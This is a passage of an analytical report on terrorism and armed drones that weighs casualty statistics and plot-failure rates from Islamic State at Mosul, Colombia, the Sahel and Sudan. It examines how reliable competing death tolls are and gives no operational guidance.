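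The European figure is much lower. RUSI (2016), writing for the same consortium as Ellis and colleagues, found leakage by 46 per cent of perpetrators, with no significant difference between religiously inspired and right-wing attackers. But friends or family received 45 per cent of the leaks by religiously inspired attackers and only 18 per cent of those by right-wing ones. Patchy press coverage may explain some of the gap between the European and other figures, because researchers who find no report of a warning have to record that there was none.

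By any of these figures, someone else knew what a large share of lone attackers intended. The Institute for Economics & Peace is still right that they seldom leave a clear intelligence footprint, because a remark to a sister does not appear in intercepted calls. Preventing such attacks therefore depends on whether the person who heard the remark reports it.

Leakage helps explain the record only if somebody acts on it, and these percentages do not measure how often that happens. They include people who told others and attacked anyway. Researchers also collect this evidence after an arrest or an attack, when relatives reinterpret remarks that had seemed like bluster. Many angry people say similar things and do nothing, so a relative who heard such remarks beforehand would usually have been right not to expect a massacre.

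The Bondi attack may show why the rare exceptions succeed. Family members often hear about a plan, but according to police, the person closest to each attacker was the other attacker. A father and son don't need to recruit, and neither has to worry that the other is an informer. Jenkins thinks fear of informers keeps most American plots to a single person.

### Attacks that are not meant to kill

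Many terrorists do not try to kill anyone. Turner, Chermak and Freilich note in *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe* that the overwhelming majority of attacks cause no deaths and that some groups and movements deliberately avoid killing. This helps explain why mass-casualty attacks are such a small share of terrorism, much of which targets property or is meant to frighten.

It is a weak reply to Jenkins, however, because the jihadist groups whose sympathisers he counted do call for killing, and a follower who acts on that call usually means to kill.

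Turner and colleagues also tried to compare lone actors fairly with other terrorists by looking only at attackers who had meant to kill. They took 230 homicides from the US Extremist Crime Database and adjusted for the weapon, ideology, number of attackers and other factors. For every death caused by a lone actor, people acting with loose associates caused 0.40, and members of informal or formal groups caused just over 0.60. When the injured were counted too, these figures fell to slightly more than 0.20 and about 0.30. They describe most of the differences in deaths as marginal.

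These results agree with Phillips's finding that lone attackers in the United States are usually deadlier than groups. But a sample of homicides leaves out everyone who tried to kill and failed. It can show how much harm attackers do when they kill, but not whether a person acting alone is more likely to kill someone.

### How many plots fail

According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, the authorities foiled 97 per cent of Islamic State plots that involved a minor between 2022 and 2025, and 68 per cent of those that involved only adults. The Index's summary presents these as rates for all terrorist plots, but the chart behind them covers only Islamic State plots. The first figure is based on 31 plots, of which 30 failed, so one more attack would have lowered it to 94 per cent.

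About one in three adult plots reached the attack stage, compared with one in 31 plots involving a minor. The Institute says this is because young people are careless about what they write online, and because parents, teachers and friends notice changes in their behaviour. Teenagers are also usually watched more closely day to day than adults, which is probably part of the reason.

The Institute also reports that lone actors are three times as likely to carry out an attack as groups of two or more. Its breakdown of jihadist plots in Europe from 1994 to 2021 shows the same pattern for both adults and minors. The obvious reason is that each additional member could talk, lose his nerve or turn out to be an informer.

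The threefold advantage is less alarming than it sounds because "success" here means launching the attack, and many launched attacks kill nobody. The ratio is also probably inflated, because a lone plotter who changes his mind leaves no trace, while a group that breaks up leaves messages and witnesses.

The share of plots foiled also depends on how agencies count them. ASIO says that it and the police have disrupted 28 major plots in Australia since September 2014, but those plots might not all have led to attacks.

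### Younger and faster recruits

If willing attackers are scarce, a sudden increase in their number should produce more attacks, and there are signs of such an increase. Children and adolescents accounted for 42 per cent of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025, three times their share in 2021, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. British police arrested 82 minors for terrorism-related offences in the year to March 2024, compared with 12 in 2019. French prosecutors charged 18 minors in 2024, up from two in 2022.

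Radicalisation also seems to take less time than it used to. The Institute puts the average time between a person's first exposure to extremist material and an attack at 18 months in 2005 and 13 months in 2016, and thinks it can now be a few weeks.

"Young" does not always mean the same thing in these figures. INTERPOL's *Youth radicalization* reports that young people make up 70 per cent of terrorism detainees in France and 71 per cent in Singapore, but it includes young adults. Minors were 20 per cent of French terrorism cases in 2024. The numbers of investigations and arrests also depend on where the police look. If officers now monitor the platforms that teenagers use, they will find more teenagers, including many who would have done no more than talk.

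Attacks in the West rose from 32 in 2023 to 52 in 2024 and 53 in 2025, but deaths fell to an unusual low in 2024 and only returned to about their long-run average in 2025. The New Orleans attacker was 42, the two Bondi Beach attackers were 50 and 24, Breivik was 32, and the Nice attacker was 31. All of them apparently planned for months or longer, so the deadliest attackers look very different from a fifteen-year-old who has been watching propaganda for three weeks.

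Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Index, argues that the growing number of young recruits makes up for their lack of skill and sustains the overall threat. The foil rates do not support this for attacks that are carried out. Adult plots were about ten times as likely to be carried out, so it would take about ten plots involving minors to produce as many attacks as one adult plot. The argument is stronger as a claim about the burden on police, who have to investigate each teenager and may miss an adult while they do so.

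Faster radicalisation could still make policing less effective, because it leaves relatives and officers less time to notice it. The foil rates do not yet show this effect. The one plot in 31 that succeeded comes from 2022 to 2025, when radicalisation was supposedly already quick. But the numbers are small, and two or three successful attacks by teenagers would change the rate substantially.

A shortage of willing people can therefore still explain the record, if "willing" means more than angry and radicalised. Few people seem both willing to kill strangers and able to keep to a plan for months without giving it away. Their number can change. Deaths in the West peaked in 2016, when Islamic State was calling on its followers to attack at home, and Jenkins expected occasional spurts as one attack inspired another. Armed groups fighting wars do not face the same shortage. Islamic State had thousands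 of fighters when it began using small drones in Iraq.

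## Islamic State's drones at Mosul and the armed groups that followed

In October 2016, two Kurdish soldiers in northern Iraq were examining an Islamic State drone when a bomb hidden inside it killed them. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a Combating Terrorism Center study, treats this as the first time the group killed anyone with a drone. Over the following year, the group dropped bombs from small drones more often than any armed group had before. Islamic State had money, workshops, thousands of fighters and few scruples about killing civilians, so its campaign is a good test of how much harm small drones do when a group has willing people and intends to kill.

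### Mosul and Raqqa

The battle for Mosul, Iraq's second city, began that same month and lasted until July 2017. Around the start of 2017, coalition forces saw about one drone a day near the city, according to Defense One's *The Drones of ISIS* (2017). By February the group was flying 10 to 15 a day against Iraqi troops, a US military spokesman said in a news report copied on the blog intuitivefred888 (2017). General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, described a 24-hour period early that year when 70 drones were in the air. At one point 12 were overhead at once, and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Coalition jets controlled the airspace high above the drones, but soldiers on the ground could only shoot at them with small arms.

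At the peak, in spring 2017, Islamic State carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria, according to Rassler. Ten to 15 flights a day is at least 300 a month, so most flights were probably not bombing runs. The group also used drones to watch its enemies, to help its other weapons find their targets and to film propaganda. Drones therefore contributed to some deaths from car bombs and mortars, but nobody can say how many.

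The bombs fell mainly on troops, vehicles and supplies. In June 2017 a soldier in the Syrian force attacking Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, told French journalists that drones targeted supply lines and ammunition depots every day. He said they had bombed his unit three times that morning, and he expected 15 or 16 attacks by evening.

Mosul's residents suffered too. One said in February 2017 that you couldn't leave the house without checking the sky. A surgeon in the city estimated that his hospital was receiving at least ten patients a day injured in drone attacks.

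US military officials believed that the drone bombs killed more than a dozen people, and Rassler adds that they injured dozens more. The surgeon's estimate of ten patients a day would exceed "dozens" within a week. He may have exaggerated, or the officials may have been thinking mainly of soldiers. The true death toll could be several times the official one and still be very small for a battle that killed thousands.

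### Why the campaign faded

By June 2017, Islamic State was flying one or two drones a day at Mosul, mostly to observe, and American officials considered the threat "effectively neutralized". They credited the counter-drone equipment that the coalition had rushed to the city. Coalition aircraft had also been bombing launch sites and workshops since January. Observers reported only seven Islamic State drones in all of September.

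Rassler's evidence suggests that losing territory mattered at least as much. Holding cities for years had given the group factories, explosives and time. Forms that Iraqi forces recovered in Mosul show that its fighters, under a central committee for weapons production, were keeping records of drone missions in 2015, at least a year before the bombing began. The timing also fits. In June 2017, Islamic State had nearly lost Mosul, and its flights there had almost stopped. It was still defending Raqqa, which it lost in October, and the soldier near that city was describing bombing all day long.

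Cutting off supplies seems to have had less effect. In December 2015 an air strike in Syria killed Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had bought drone parts for the group through companies in Britain, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates. The drone campaign peaked more than a year later. Rassler thinks several purchasing networks supplied the group, because the drones that investigators later traced from the battlefield came from different sellers.

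### Why it did not spread to the West

Many analysts expected drone bombing to reach Western cities. One, quoted in Global Risk Insights' *Rising drone capabilities of non-state actors* (2018), called a drone attack in the West "a question of when, not if". She didn't necessarily expect it to kill more people than a backpack bomb, unless it hit an airliner, but thought it would spread more fear. Rassler predicted that other groups would copy the method elsewhere, and they have, almost entirely in places that already had armed conflicts. Outside war zones, a few people have planned drone attacks, but there has been nothing like the campaign at Mosul.

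*Beyond the Buzz* (2017), published by the risk-intelligence company RANE during the campaign, gave a reason why such attacks would be harder in the West. Islamic State had military munitions, but an attacker in a Western country would have to make a bomb. Even the men the group sent to attack Paris in 2015 had trouble with their bombs. Home-made explosives also failed at New Orleans and Bondi Beach, so this obstacle has lasted.

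The money that Sujan's network sent abroad is better evidence, because it shows what Islamic State's own people chose when they had access to drones. Over several months in 2015, Sujan and his brother sent more than $8,000 to Mohamed Elshinawy, a man in Maryland, for an attack in the United States. He had acquired no drones or drone parts when federal agents arrested him. The network also sent $50,000 intended for a close associate of the man behind the July 2016 attack on a bakery in Dhaka, but Bangladeshi authorities seized the money. Gunmen carried out that attack, in which 24 people died.

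A drone helps a soldier because it crosses a front line that he can't. An attacker in a city at peace can usually walk or drive to his target, so a truck or a rifle is simpler. Cheaper or better drones could change this, and nine years without a drone campaign in the West is not a long time. But the absence of one is what we would expect if willing attackers are still scarce and bombs are still hard to make.

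### A dataset of 1,122 attacks

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) gives the fullest count of drone attacks by armed groups, with 1,122 from 2006 to 2023. It uses news alerts, the Global Terrorism Database, a conflict map, other researchers' lists and, in the later work, social media. The Houthis in Yemen carried out 431 of the attacks and Islamic State 257. Groups with ties to Iran account for 53.9 per cent of the total. Just over nine in ten attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa. The busiest year was 2023, followed by 2017, when Islamic State carried out almost all the attacks while defending Mosul and Raqqa.

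His main results are these:

- Armed groups aimed 50.5 per cent of the attacks at military targets. The target is unknown in 24.6 per cent, mostly because defenders brought the drone down first.
- About half the attacks, 50.8 per cent, reached their target. Defenders intercepted 37.3 per cent, and the outcome of the rest is unknown.
- In 79 per cent of attacks the group used a single drone. The two largest used 17 and 14, and defenders reportedly stopped every one.

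The figure of 79 per cent may be a little high, because Haugstvedt recorded one drone unless a report indicated more, and two if it mentioned several without a number. The dataset also misses many attacks. It has only 22 in Mexico, where officials report far more, because he included incidents only if they had a date, place and target he could check.

The attacks killed 494 people and injured 868. Haugstvedt found death tolls for 623 of them, an average of 0.79 deaths per attack, but he warns that two attacks distort the average. Missiles and drones together killed 111 soldiers at Marib, Yemen, in 2020 and at least 89 people at a military college in Homs, Syria, in 2023. Those two attacks account for 200 of the 494 deaths.

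| Which attacks | Sum | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|
| All with a known toll | 494 / 623 | 0.79 |
| Without Marib and Homs | 294 / 621 | 0.47 |
| Without them, counting every unknown toll as zero | 294 / 1,120 | 0.26 |

The last row is a lower limit because some attacks with no reported toll must have killed someone, though journalists are less likely to report a number when a drone crashed in a field. Armed groups' drone attacks therefore killed between 0.25 and 0.5 people on average, compared with 1.8 for all terrorist attacks in 2025. This range is too high for small drones, because the dataset includes the military drones that Iran supplies to the Houthis and Hezbollah, and because some groups fired rockets or missiles in the same attack.

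### Whether low tolls show restraint

Haugstvedt infers that armed groups do not actively seek mass casualties with their drones. His evidence is that they mostly choose guarded targets, although unprotected people would be easier to kill, and that all but a few attacks have killed few people. Haugstvedt and Jacobsen (2020), in *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?*, had already drawn much the same conclusion from 440 attacks, but added that death tolls might rise if groups chose different targets.

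The choice of targets is weak evidence for this, because groups at war have reason to bomb the soldiers who are shooting at them and taking their territory. An Islamic State commander who sent a drone against an Iraqi column at Mosul was defending his position, whatever he thought about killing civilians. Counting targets would also have greatly overstated the group's restraint in 2025, when it and its affiliates aimed most of their attacks at soldiers and police but killed mostly civilians.

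Guarded targets can also be crowded. The Houthis killed 111 people in an attack on a military compound at Marib, which meets any of the usual thresholds for a mass-casualty attack. Haugstvedt's own definition, an event that overwhelms local emergency services, doesn't exclude attacks on soldiers.

Haugstvedt's coding of targets is also a problem. It classes 57.8 per cent of them as hard, including many airports, merchant ships and oil refineries, because they are better protected than a market or a town square. That is a reasonable description of their security, but an attack on a civilian airport is poor evidence that the attacker wanted to spare civilians. The Houthis carried out 88.2 per cent of the attacks on civilian airports. Haugstvedt acknowledges that the character of a target is hard to judge from a distance.

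Small payloads explain the low death tolls more simply than restraint does. An attack with one small drone usually kills few people, whatever the attacker hopes for. Islamic State was almost certainly not holding back, since it advertised its massacres. Yet its drones killed perhaps one person for every twenty attacks, based on the official estimate of just over a dozen deaths and Haugstvedt's count of 257 attacks. The real rate was probably higher, given what the surgeon in Mosul described. The group had other weapons for killing on a large scale.

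Some drone attacks are not meant to kill many people. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, lists killing chosen individuals as one use of drones. Islamic State also got publicity from strikes that did little damage. Its January 2017 video showed nearly a dozen bombs landing close to their targets, though Rassler warns that the group had edited it carefully.

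Restraint may still matter for some groups. In an earlier study of 258 attacks, Haugstvedt found that armed groups' drones killed an average of 0.17 civilians per attack and injured 0.43. He argued that groups seeking local support might do better to avoid drones, since harming civilians could turn people towards the security forces. This gives such groups a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that care, rather than small bombs, kept deaths low.

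Haugstvedt's inference therefore correctly describes how most groups use drones, but its account of their intentions is doubtful. This matters for forecasting because, if restraint held the toll down, a more ruthless group could raise it with the same equipment. Islamic State was such a group, and it did not raise the toll.

### More groups, but fewer newcomers

Drones have spread much further since Haugstvedt's data ended. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 469 non-state groups used drones in an attack at least once over five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. These groups include insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels. In 2025 they used drones in at least 17 countries, including Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria.

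ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but its figures suggest that fewer groups are now starting to use drones each year. If 58 of the 469 groups started in 2025, the other 411 entered the count over the previous four years, or about 100 a year. Some of those had probably used drones before the period began, so the slowdown is probably smaller than it looks.

A count of groups also gives a village militia that flew one drone once the same weight as the Houthis, so it is a poor measure of harm, though a good one of how widely the skill has spread. The best recent evidence on harm comes from Colombia, where several organisations have counted attacks by largely the same groups.

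### Colombia

Colombia's first recorded attack with an explosive drone took place in July 2023. The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026) used ACLED data to report that by June 2026 armed groups there were carrying out more drone attacks than those anywhere else in the Americas, including Mexico. Nearly all the attackers belong to either the EMC, a faction of the former FARC guerrillas that rejected the 2016 peace deal, or the National Liberation Army (ELN).

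Everyone who counts finds a steep rise, but the totals differ widely:

| Who counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 | |
| Defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 | |
| Security forces | 2 | 119 | 277 | 318 by 1 October |
| United Nations | | | | 121 by 31 May |

The figures from ACLED and the ministry appear in The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The security forces' figures come from an analysis by the Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a Colombian think tank, reproduced in Radio Santa Fe's *En Colombia cada 20 horas se registra un ataque con drones* (2026). The United Nations published its count in *Attacks with Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS) Carrying Explosive Devices in Colombia* (2026). Two official series differ for the same year, so the exact growth rate is unreliable.

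The foundation counted 31 people killed and 456 wounded by the drones from 2024 to 1 October 2026. Over 714 attacks, that is one death for every 23, close to the rough figure for Islamic State. The EMC and the ELN live off local taxes and the drug trade, and their reasons to kill or spare people are quite different from Islamic State's. The similar death rates in such different campaigns are evidence that the size of the weapon determines the death toll.

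It isn't strong evidence, because the foundation's death toll is probably too low. The foundation lists 61 civilians killed or wounded over 33 months. The United Nations found that 32 per cent of the 166 people killed or wounded in the first five months of 2026 were civilians, or about 53. That would leave only eight for the other 28 months, yet a single attack in Suárez on 1 June 2026 seriously injured six children and an adult, according to Latin America Reports' *Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones*. The United Nations counted 21 deaths in 121 attacks, or 0.17 per attack. That rate is probably too high, because the researchers worked from open sources and probably missed attacks that hurt nobody. Both rates are well below Haugstvedt's 0.47.

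The ministry says it detected nearly 9,000 attempted drone attacks in 2025 and blocked about 96 per cent of them. That leaves around 360, close to the 333 attacks it recorded. If these numbers are right, attempts have risen sharply while successes and deaths have stayed low. But soldiers who disable a drone near a base can't always tell whether it was armed, so some of the 9,000 may have been scouting drones. The foundation warns that armed groups are adapting to the defences.

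The deadliest attacks have killed small numbers of soldiers. An ELN attack that killed six led the government to start buying anti-drone systems, Colombia One reports. On 30 November 2026 drones hit an army base in the northern department of Bolívar. ABC News' *Drone attack kills a soldier in northern Colombia as fighting intensifies* (2026) first reported one dead and six injured, and The Rio Times' *Colombia Base Drone Attack Kills 3 Soldiers* (2026) later reported three dead and at least 12 wounded. Another drone attack on a base in the same area had killed three soldiers earlier that month. An attack in the first half of the year used at least 15 drones at once and wounded two soldiers. None of these attacks reaches even Quillen's threshold of 25 dead and injured.

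The one possible exception is the loss of a police helicopter in August 2025, which killed 13 officers. Garrison blames drones in *Drone Warfare*, a personal newsletter, but *Colombia on alert as dissident groups ramp up drone attacks*, a news summary from Briefly, says the helicopter landed on a mine. The foundation probably left those 13 out, since it counts only 25 dead soldiers and police for the whole period and the United Nations' figures imply that most of those 25 died in 2026.

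Attacks rose further after Abelardo de la Espriella became president in August 2026, cancelled peace talks and stepped up raids and air strikes. ACLED counted 95 drone attacks on soldiers and police in his first 100 days, 75 per cent more than in the previous 100. Zócalo's *Aumentan ataques con drones bomba en Colombia, se registra uno diario* (2026) puts the year's total by November at 358. The rate of attempted attacks in this conflict depends on what the government does as well as on what the groups can buy.

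Harm to civilians has grown as the attacks have spread. Armed groups used drones in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025, and ACLED recorded a sharp rise in attacks affecting civilians between the two years. In early 2026 an explosive from a drone hit a house in the village of La Jagua and killed three people. In May the authorities disabled an armed drone near Bogotá's main airport. The intended target is unclear because the airport is next to a military air base.

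In November 2026 drones attacked a police station in Cúcuta, a large city on the Venezuelan border. They injured a couple and their child and damaged more than 60 homes, according to *Illegal armed group carries out first urban drone attack* (Alsema, 2026). The police station had only minor damage. The homes were reportedly damaged because the station's defences threw some of the drones off course. The defences protected the police but shifted harm to their neighbours, which a simple count of interceptions would miss.

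The foundation also lists effects that casualty counts leave out. Fear of drones has driven some people from their homes, kept others from leaving theirs and tightened the groups' control over villages. In these places the drones work as terrorism in the ordinary sense, because they frighten many more people than they hurt.

### The Sahel

JNIM carried out its first armed drone strike in September 2023, according to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. By June 2025 it had used drones in more than a dozen coordinated operations in Mali, Burkina Faso and Togo. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* cites ACLED's count of at least 69 JNIM drone strikes in Mali and Burkina Faso, and about 20 by two Islamic State affiliates, mostly in Nigeria. By March 2026 JNIM had used drones in more than 100 violent incidents over three years, according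 to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026).

Most of JNIM's strikes have hit soldiers and allied militias. Some have hit civilians, including markets in communities that JNIM regards as siding with the government, an ACLED analyst told the BBC in a report republished as Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*. Elsewhere, too, JNIM's restraint covers only people who accept its rule. These strikes count against any general claim that groups with drones avoid crowds of civilians. Islamic State's West Africa branch had carried out about ten drone attacks, only one of which hit civilians, in June 2025. The two groups' records are the reverse of what their reputations suggest, but with so few attacks by the branch, that may be chance.

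In the Sahel, armed groups increasingly use drones alongside gunmen. In January 2026, Islamic State's Sahel branch sent nearly a dozen armed drones against troops when it attacked the international airport in Niamey, Niger's capital. JNIM and its Tuareg separatist allies also flew armed drones alongside ground fighters in their offensive across Mali, according to ADF, a magazine published by US Africa Command. Casualty figures for such assaults can't be divided between drones and gunmen, much as Haugstvedt could not separate drones from missiles at Marib.

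Gunmen still do nearly all of the killing in the region's largest attacks. JNIM had been using armed drones since 2023, but the only drone in the Institute for Economics & Peace's accounts of the twenty deadliest attacks of 2025 was one that JNIM used to watch a barracks.

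## Marib, Homs and Sudan: drone strikes that killed dozens or hundreds

Armed groups' drone attacks kill less than one person on average, but a few drone strikes have killed as many people as the worst massacres by gunmen. Haugstvedt's dataset, which ends in 2023, contains two such attacks, at Marib in Yemen and Homs in Syria. Since then, both sides in Sudan's civil war have carried out strikes on that scale.

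### Marib and Homs

In January 2020 missiles and drones hit a military compound at Marib, a government-held city in Yemen, killing 111 soldiers and wounding 30. Haugstvedt attributes the attack to the Houthis, as Yemen's government did, but the Houthis did not claim it at the time.

On 5 October 2023 a drone attack on a military college in Homs killed at least 89 people and wounded more than 300. The college was holding a graduation ceremony, so the dead included cadets' relatives as well as soldiers. Syria's government blamed foreign-backed terrorist groups. No group claimed the attack, and Haugstvedt does not identify a perpetrator.

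Haugstvedt classes Marib and Homs as combined drone and missile attacks and gives no separate toll for the drones. At Marib the missiles probably did most of the killing, because the Houthis' missiles carry much heavier warheads than their drones. Homs is less clear, because Syria's military mentioned only drones carrying explosives at the time. The data to 2023 contain no case in which an armed group clearly killed 100 people with drones alone.

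### The Sudanese army's strikes

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that once served the same government, since April 2023. The UN human rights office confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026 and attributed over 1,630 of them to drones, according to its November press release, republished as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). This drone toll is more than three times what Haugstvedt found for all armed groups over 18 years, though it includes strikes by an army, which his count excludes.

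By the UN's count, the deadliest strike of October 2026 killed at least 139 people when it hit a transport truck at Dibab in West Kordofan on the 18th. The first reports, in AFP's *Sudan army strike in disputed territory kills 53* (2026), put the toll at 80. The UN's account of 23 October, republished as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), does not name the attacker, but the RSF controls the town, which suggests that the army carried out the strike.

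A day later, drones struck Amiet market in Abyei, a region that Sudan and South Sudan both claim. They set fire to a fuel depot, which was still burning the next day. Abyei's administration and South Sudan's government blamed the Sudanese army. Machol (2026) reported in *Drone strike on a market in disputed African region of Abyei* that a senior Sudanese officer, speaking anonymously, admitted the strike to the Associated Press. He said that the army had aimed at fuel tankers bound for the RSF and that the dead were RSF members or smugglers. The Associated Press could not verify his account. Abyei's information minister, Yohanna Akol Ngor, said the depot supplied local businesses.

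Estimates of the death toll at Abyei run from 30 to 226. Local officials first announced 53 deaths, then 73, and then 153, according to AFP and allAfrica's *'Many Still Missing' As Abyei Market Drone Strike Toll Rises* (2026). Ngor then told a South Sudanese radio station that one mass grave held 153 victims and a second held 73, which is the source of the 226 in Ynet's *At least 226 reported killed in Sudan drone strike on crowded market* (2026). Officials had already announced 73 and 153 as successive totals, so the 226 may count 73 deaths twice.

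UN News reported more than 80 dead on 23 October. On 5 November Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the Security Council that the strikes had killed at least 30 people and injured about 59. He said peacekeepers were still checking whether that toll was too low, according to a second UN report, republished as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

Thirty deaths is a safe minimum, since one witness told Reuters he had seen 28 burned bodies in one place. The true number could be much higher, because the fire left some bodies unrecognizable and many people were missing. The estimate of 226 is the least reliable. The UN's special envoy for the region has urged an independent investigation, and the head of Sudan's Abyei committee asked the UN force there for one, according to The Rio Times' *Sudan Official Asks UN to Probe Abyei Attack* (2026).

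Five weeks before the October drone strikes, clashes between members of local communities killed 124 people in and around the same market. Lacroix called the October strikes the first of their kind in Abyei, so drones played no part in the earlier deaths.

On 26 October a strike hit a market in Nyala, the RSF-held capital of South Darfur. Emergency Lawyers, a Sudanese rights group, counted more than 100 dead and 113 wounded, many of them women and children. Doctors Without Borders reported 36 bodies and about 150 wounded at the hospital it supports, and blamed the army in a statement published as allAfrica's *Soudan* (2026). The Sudan Doctors Network counted at least 21 dead and attributed the deaths to shelling. The hospital's figure is the most reliable, but it excludes anyone whose body was not brought there.

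According to ABC News' *Strike on Darfur market killed civilians selling food to fighters, witnesses say* (2026), a spokesman for a force allied with the army announced on Facebook that an air strike had killed more than 150 "militia recruits" at a camp west of Nyala. It is unclear whether he meant the same attack, but witnesses partly support his account. A cigarette vendor said that hundreds of RSF fighters had gathered at the market that evening, and that the drone killed dozens of them along with women selling food. Another witness estimated that about 14 of the dead were civilians.

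### The RSF's strikes on civilians

Two of the best-documented strikes that witnesses and officials blame on the RSF happened in 2025. On 19 September a drone hit a mosque in El Fasher, North Darfur, during dawn prayers. According to Darfur24, a UN fact-finding mission said the strike killed at least 75 worshippers and that the RSF had "allegedly" carried it out. A local volunteer group also counted 75 dead, but the Sudan Doctors Network counted 43, according to DW's *Sudan* (2025). The UN mission may have relied on the volunteers' count, so the two higher counts may not be independent.

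On 4 December, drones struck a nursery in Kalogi, South Kordofan, and then the hospital treating the injured children. A Sudanese doctors' group blamed the RSF. A local official counted 79 dead, including 43 children, and warned that the real toll was probably much higher (Dabanga, *South Kordofan*). The head of the World Health Organization later put the toll at 114, including 63 children (UN News, 2025).

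The strikes continued in 2026. On 9 October an alleged RSF drone killed at least 31 people who had fled the fighting and were digging for gold near a displacement site in Blue Nile state. Most were women and children. The UN attributed to the RSF 29 drone strikes on power and fuel sites in 11 states between 20 October and 4 November. The blackouts interrupted dialysis, surgery and water supplies far from the front. A count of people killed by drones would not include any deaths that resulted.

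| Strike | Blamed | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Fasher mosque, September 2025 | RSF | 43, Sudan Doctors Network | 75, UN mission |
| Kalogi nursery and hospital, December 2025 | RSF | 79, local official | 114, World Health Organization |
| Dibab, October 2026 | Probably the army | 80, first reports | 139, UN |
| Abyei market, October 2026 | Army | 30, UN peacekeepers | 226, local minister |
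| Nyala market, October 2026 | Army | 21, Sudan Doctors Network | More than 100, Emergency Lawyers |

The lower figures for Kalogi and Dibab are early counts that later, higher ones replaced. The UN lowered its figure for Abyei, and separate groups still give different figures for El Fasher and Nyala. Even the lowest figures in the table are far above the usual toll of an armed group's drone attack.

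### What a lone attacker would not have

Experts cited by the Associated Press say that several countries in the Middle East and beyond supply drones to both sides in Sudan. The New Arab's *Sudan drone strikes killed over 1,000 in first five months of 2026* (2026) describes the RSF as backed by the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it. Iran supplies the Houthis.

Comparing the RSF with Islamic State helps show how much foreign supply matters. Both held cities, had thousands of fighters and massacred civilians. Islamic State's hobby drones killed perhaps one person for every twenty attacks, but single strikes attributed to the RSF, which has foreign suppliers, have killed dozens. The targets may explain part of the difference, since Islamic State mostly bombed defended troops, who seldom stand as close together as people at prayer.

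Supply from a state makes a very deadly drone strike possible, but defences and the choice of target still decide most outcomes. Of the Houthis' 431 drone attacks in Haugstvedt's data, the Marib attack is the only one known to have killed more than 100 people.

Homs is the hardest case for the idea that attackers need a state's support to kill this many people, because nobody has established who did it. If a Syrian rebel group built the drones without foreign help and the drones caused most of the deaths, that group killed 89 people without a state supplier. It would still have been an armed group with fighters, workshops and land to launch from. One unsolved attack in 18 years of data is weak evidence that others could repeat it, but it is a reason not to treat state supply as a requirement.

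Territory and trained crews matter because they let an attacker keep trying, whereas a lone attacker usually gets one attempt before police kill or capture him. Twenty-nine strikes across 11 states in just over two weeks take many aircraft, people who can fly them and places where the police will not come. In the first half of 2026 the UN documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets in Sudan, 20 on civilian vehicles and 16 on health facilities. Because attack sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, when armed forces strike crowded places this often, some of the strikes will kill very large numbers of people.

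Soldiers in Sudan have little reason to fear arrest, and the spokesman who boasted on Facebook about 150 dead recruits showed no concern about being investigated. The UN human rights office describes "pervasive impunity", and in May 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that drone attacks on civilians would get worse if nobody faced consequences, according to UN News' *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026). He also asked governments to stop transferring increasingly advanced armed drones to both sides. His office reported a surge in drone strikes on civilian sites that October, though impunity may not have caused it, since battle lines and supplies were also changing.

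### Whether any of these strikes is terrorism

Most databases do not count the army's strikes at Abyei and Nyala as terrorism, however many civilians they killed, because a state's forces carried them out. The UN says violations on both sides may amount to war crimes, a legal category that does not depend on who the attacker is.

The RSF is harder to classify. ACLED treats it as a non-state armed group and records that it killed over 4,200 civilians in the first 11 months of 2025, more than any other such group. After the mosque strike, groups in Darfur demanded that governments designate it a terrorist organisation, according to Sudan Tribune (2025). The strike would probably meet START's test if the RSF chose the mosque deliberately. It meets two of the three further conditions because the RSF wants political power and killing people at prayer falls outside legitimate warfare. A sceptic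 could object that the RSF behaves like one of two rival governments, since it runs much of western Sudan and has reportedly appointed its own representative to the committee that oversees Abyei.

Marib is a doubtful case for a different reason. The victims were soldiers at a base in wartime, so an analyst could fairly call the attack a military operation, though it might still count as terrorism under START's rules. The Homs attack has a stronger claim to be terrorism because families were present, but nobody can establish the motive without knowing who carried it out.

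These choices would change the figures for 2025. The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes none of its twenty deadliest attacks of that year to the RSF. The twentieth killed 43 people, the same as the lowest count for the El Fasher mosque strike. Kalogi would rank second with 114 dead, raising the number of attacks that killed more than 100 people from one to two. With the local official's count of 79, that number would stay at one. Adding both strikes would also give the list its first two attacks in which drones killed the victims.

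Adding the civilian deaths ACLED attributes to the RSF would have an even larger effect on total deaths, raising the Institute's worldwide figure of 5,582 by about three-quarters. Most of that increase would have little to do with drones, because ACLED emphasizes executions, shelling and ethnic killings in its account of the RSF's violence.

Estimates of the danger from mass-casualty drone attacks therefore depend on which attackers are counted. Armies and state-supplied forces at war now frequently carry out strikes that kill dozens of people, and Sudan alone had several in October 2026. Homs may be the only comparable attack by an armed group without a state supplier. Including Sudan's deaths in a single worldwide rate would make drone terrorism look far more common, but would add no evidence about the danger from a lone actor or small cell in a country at peace.

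## Drone plots outside war zones: Caracas, Tennessee and Belgium

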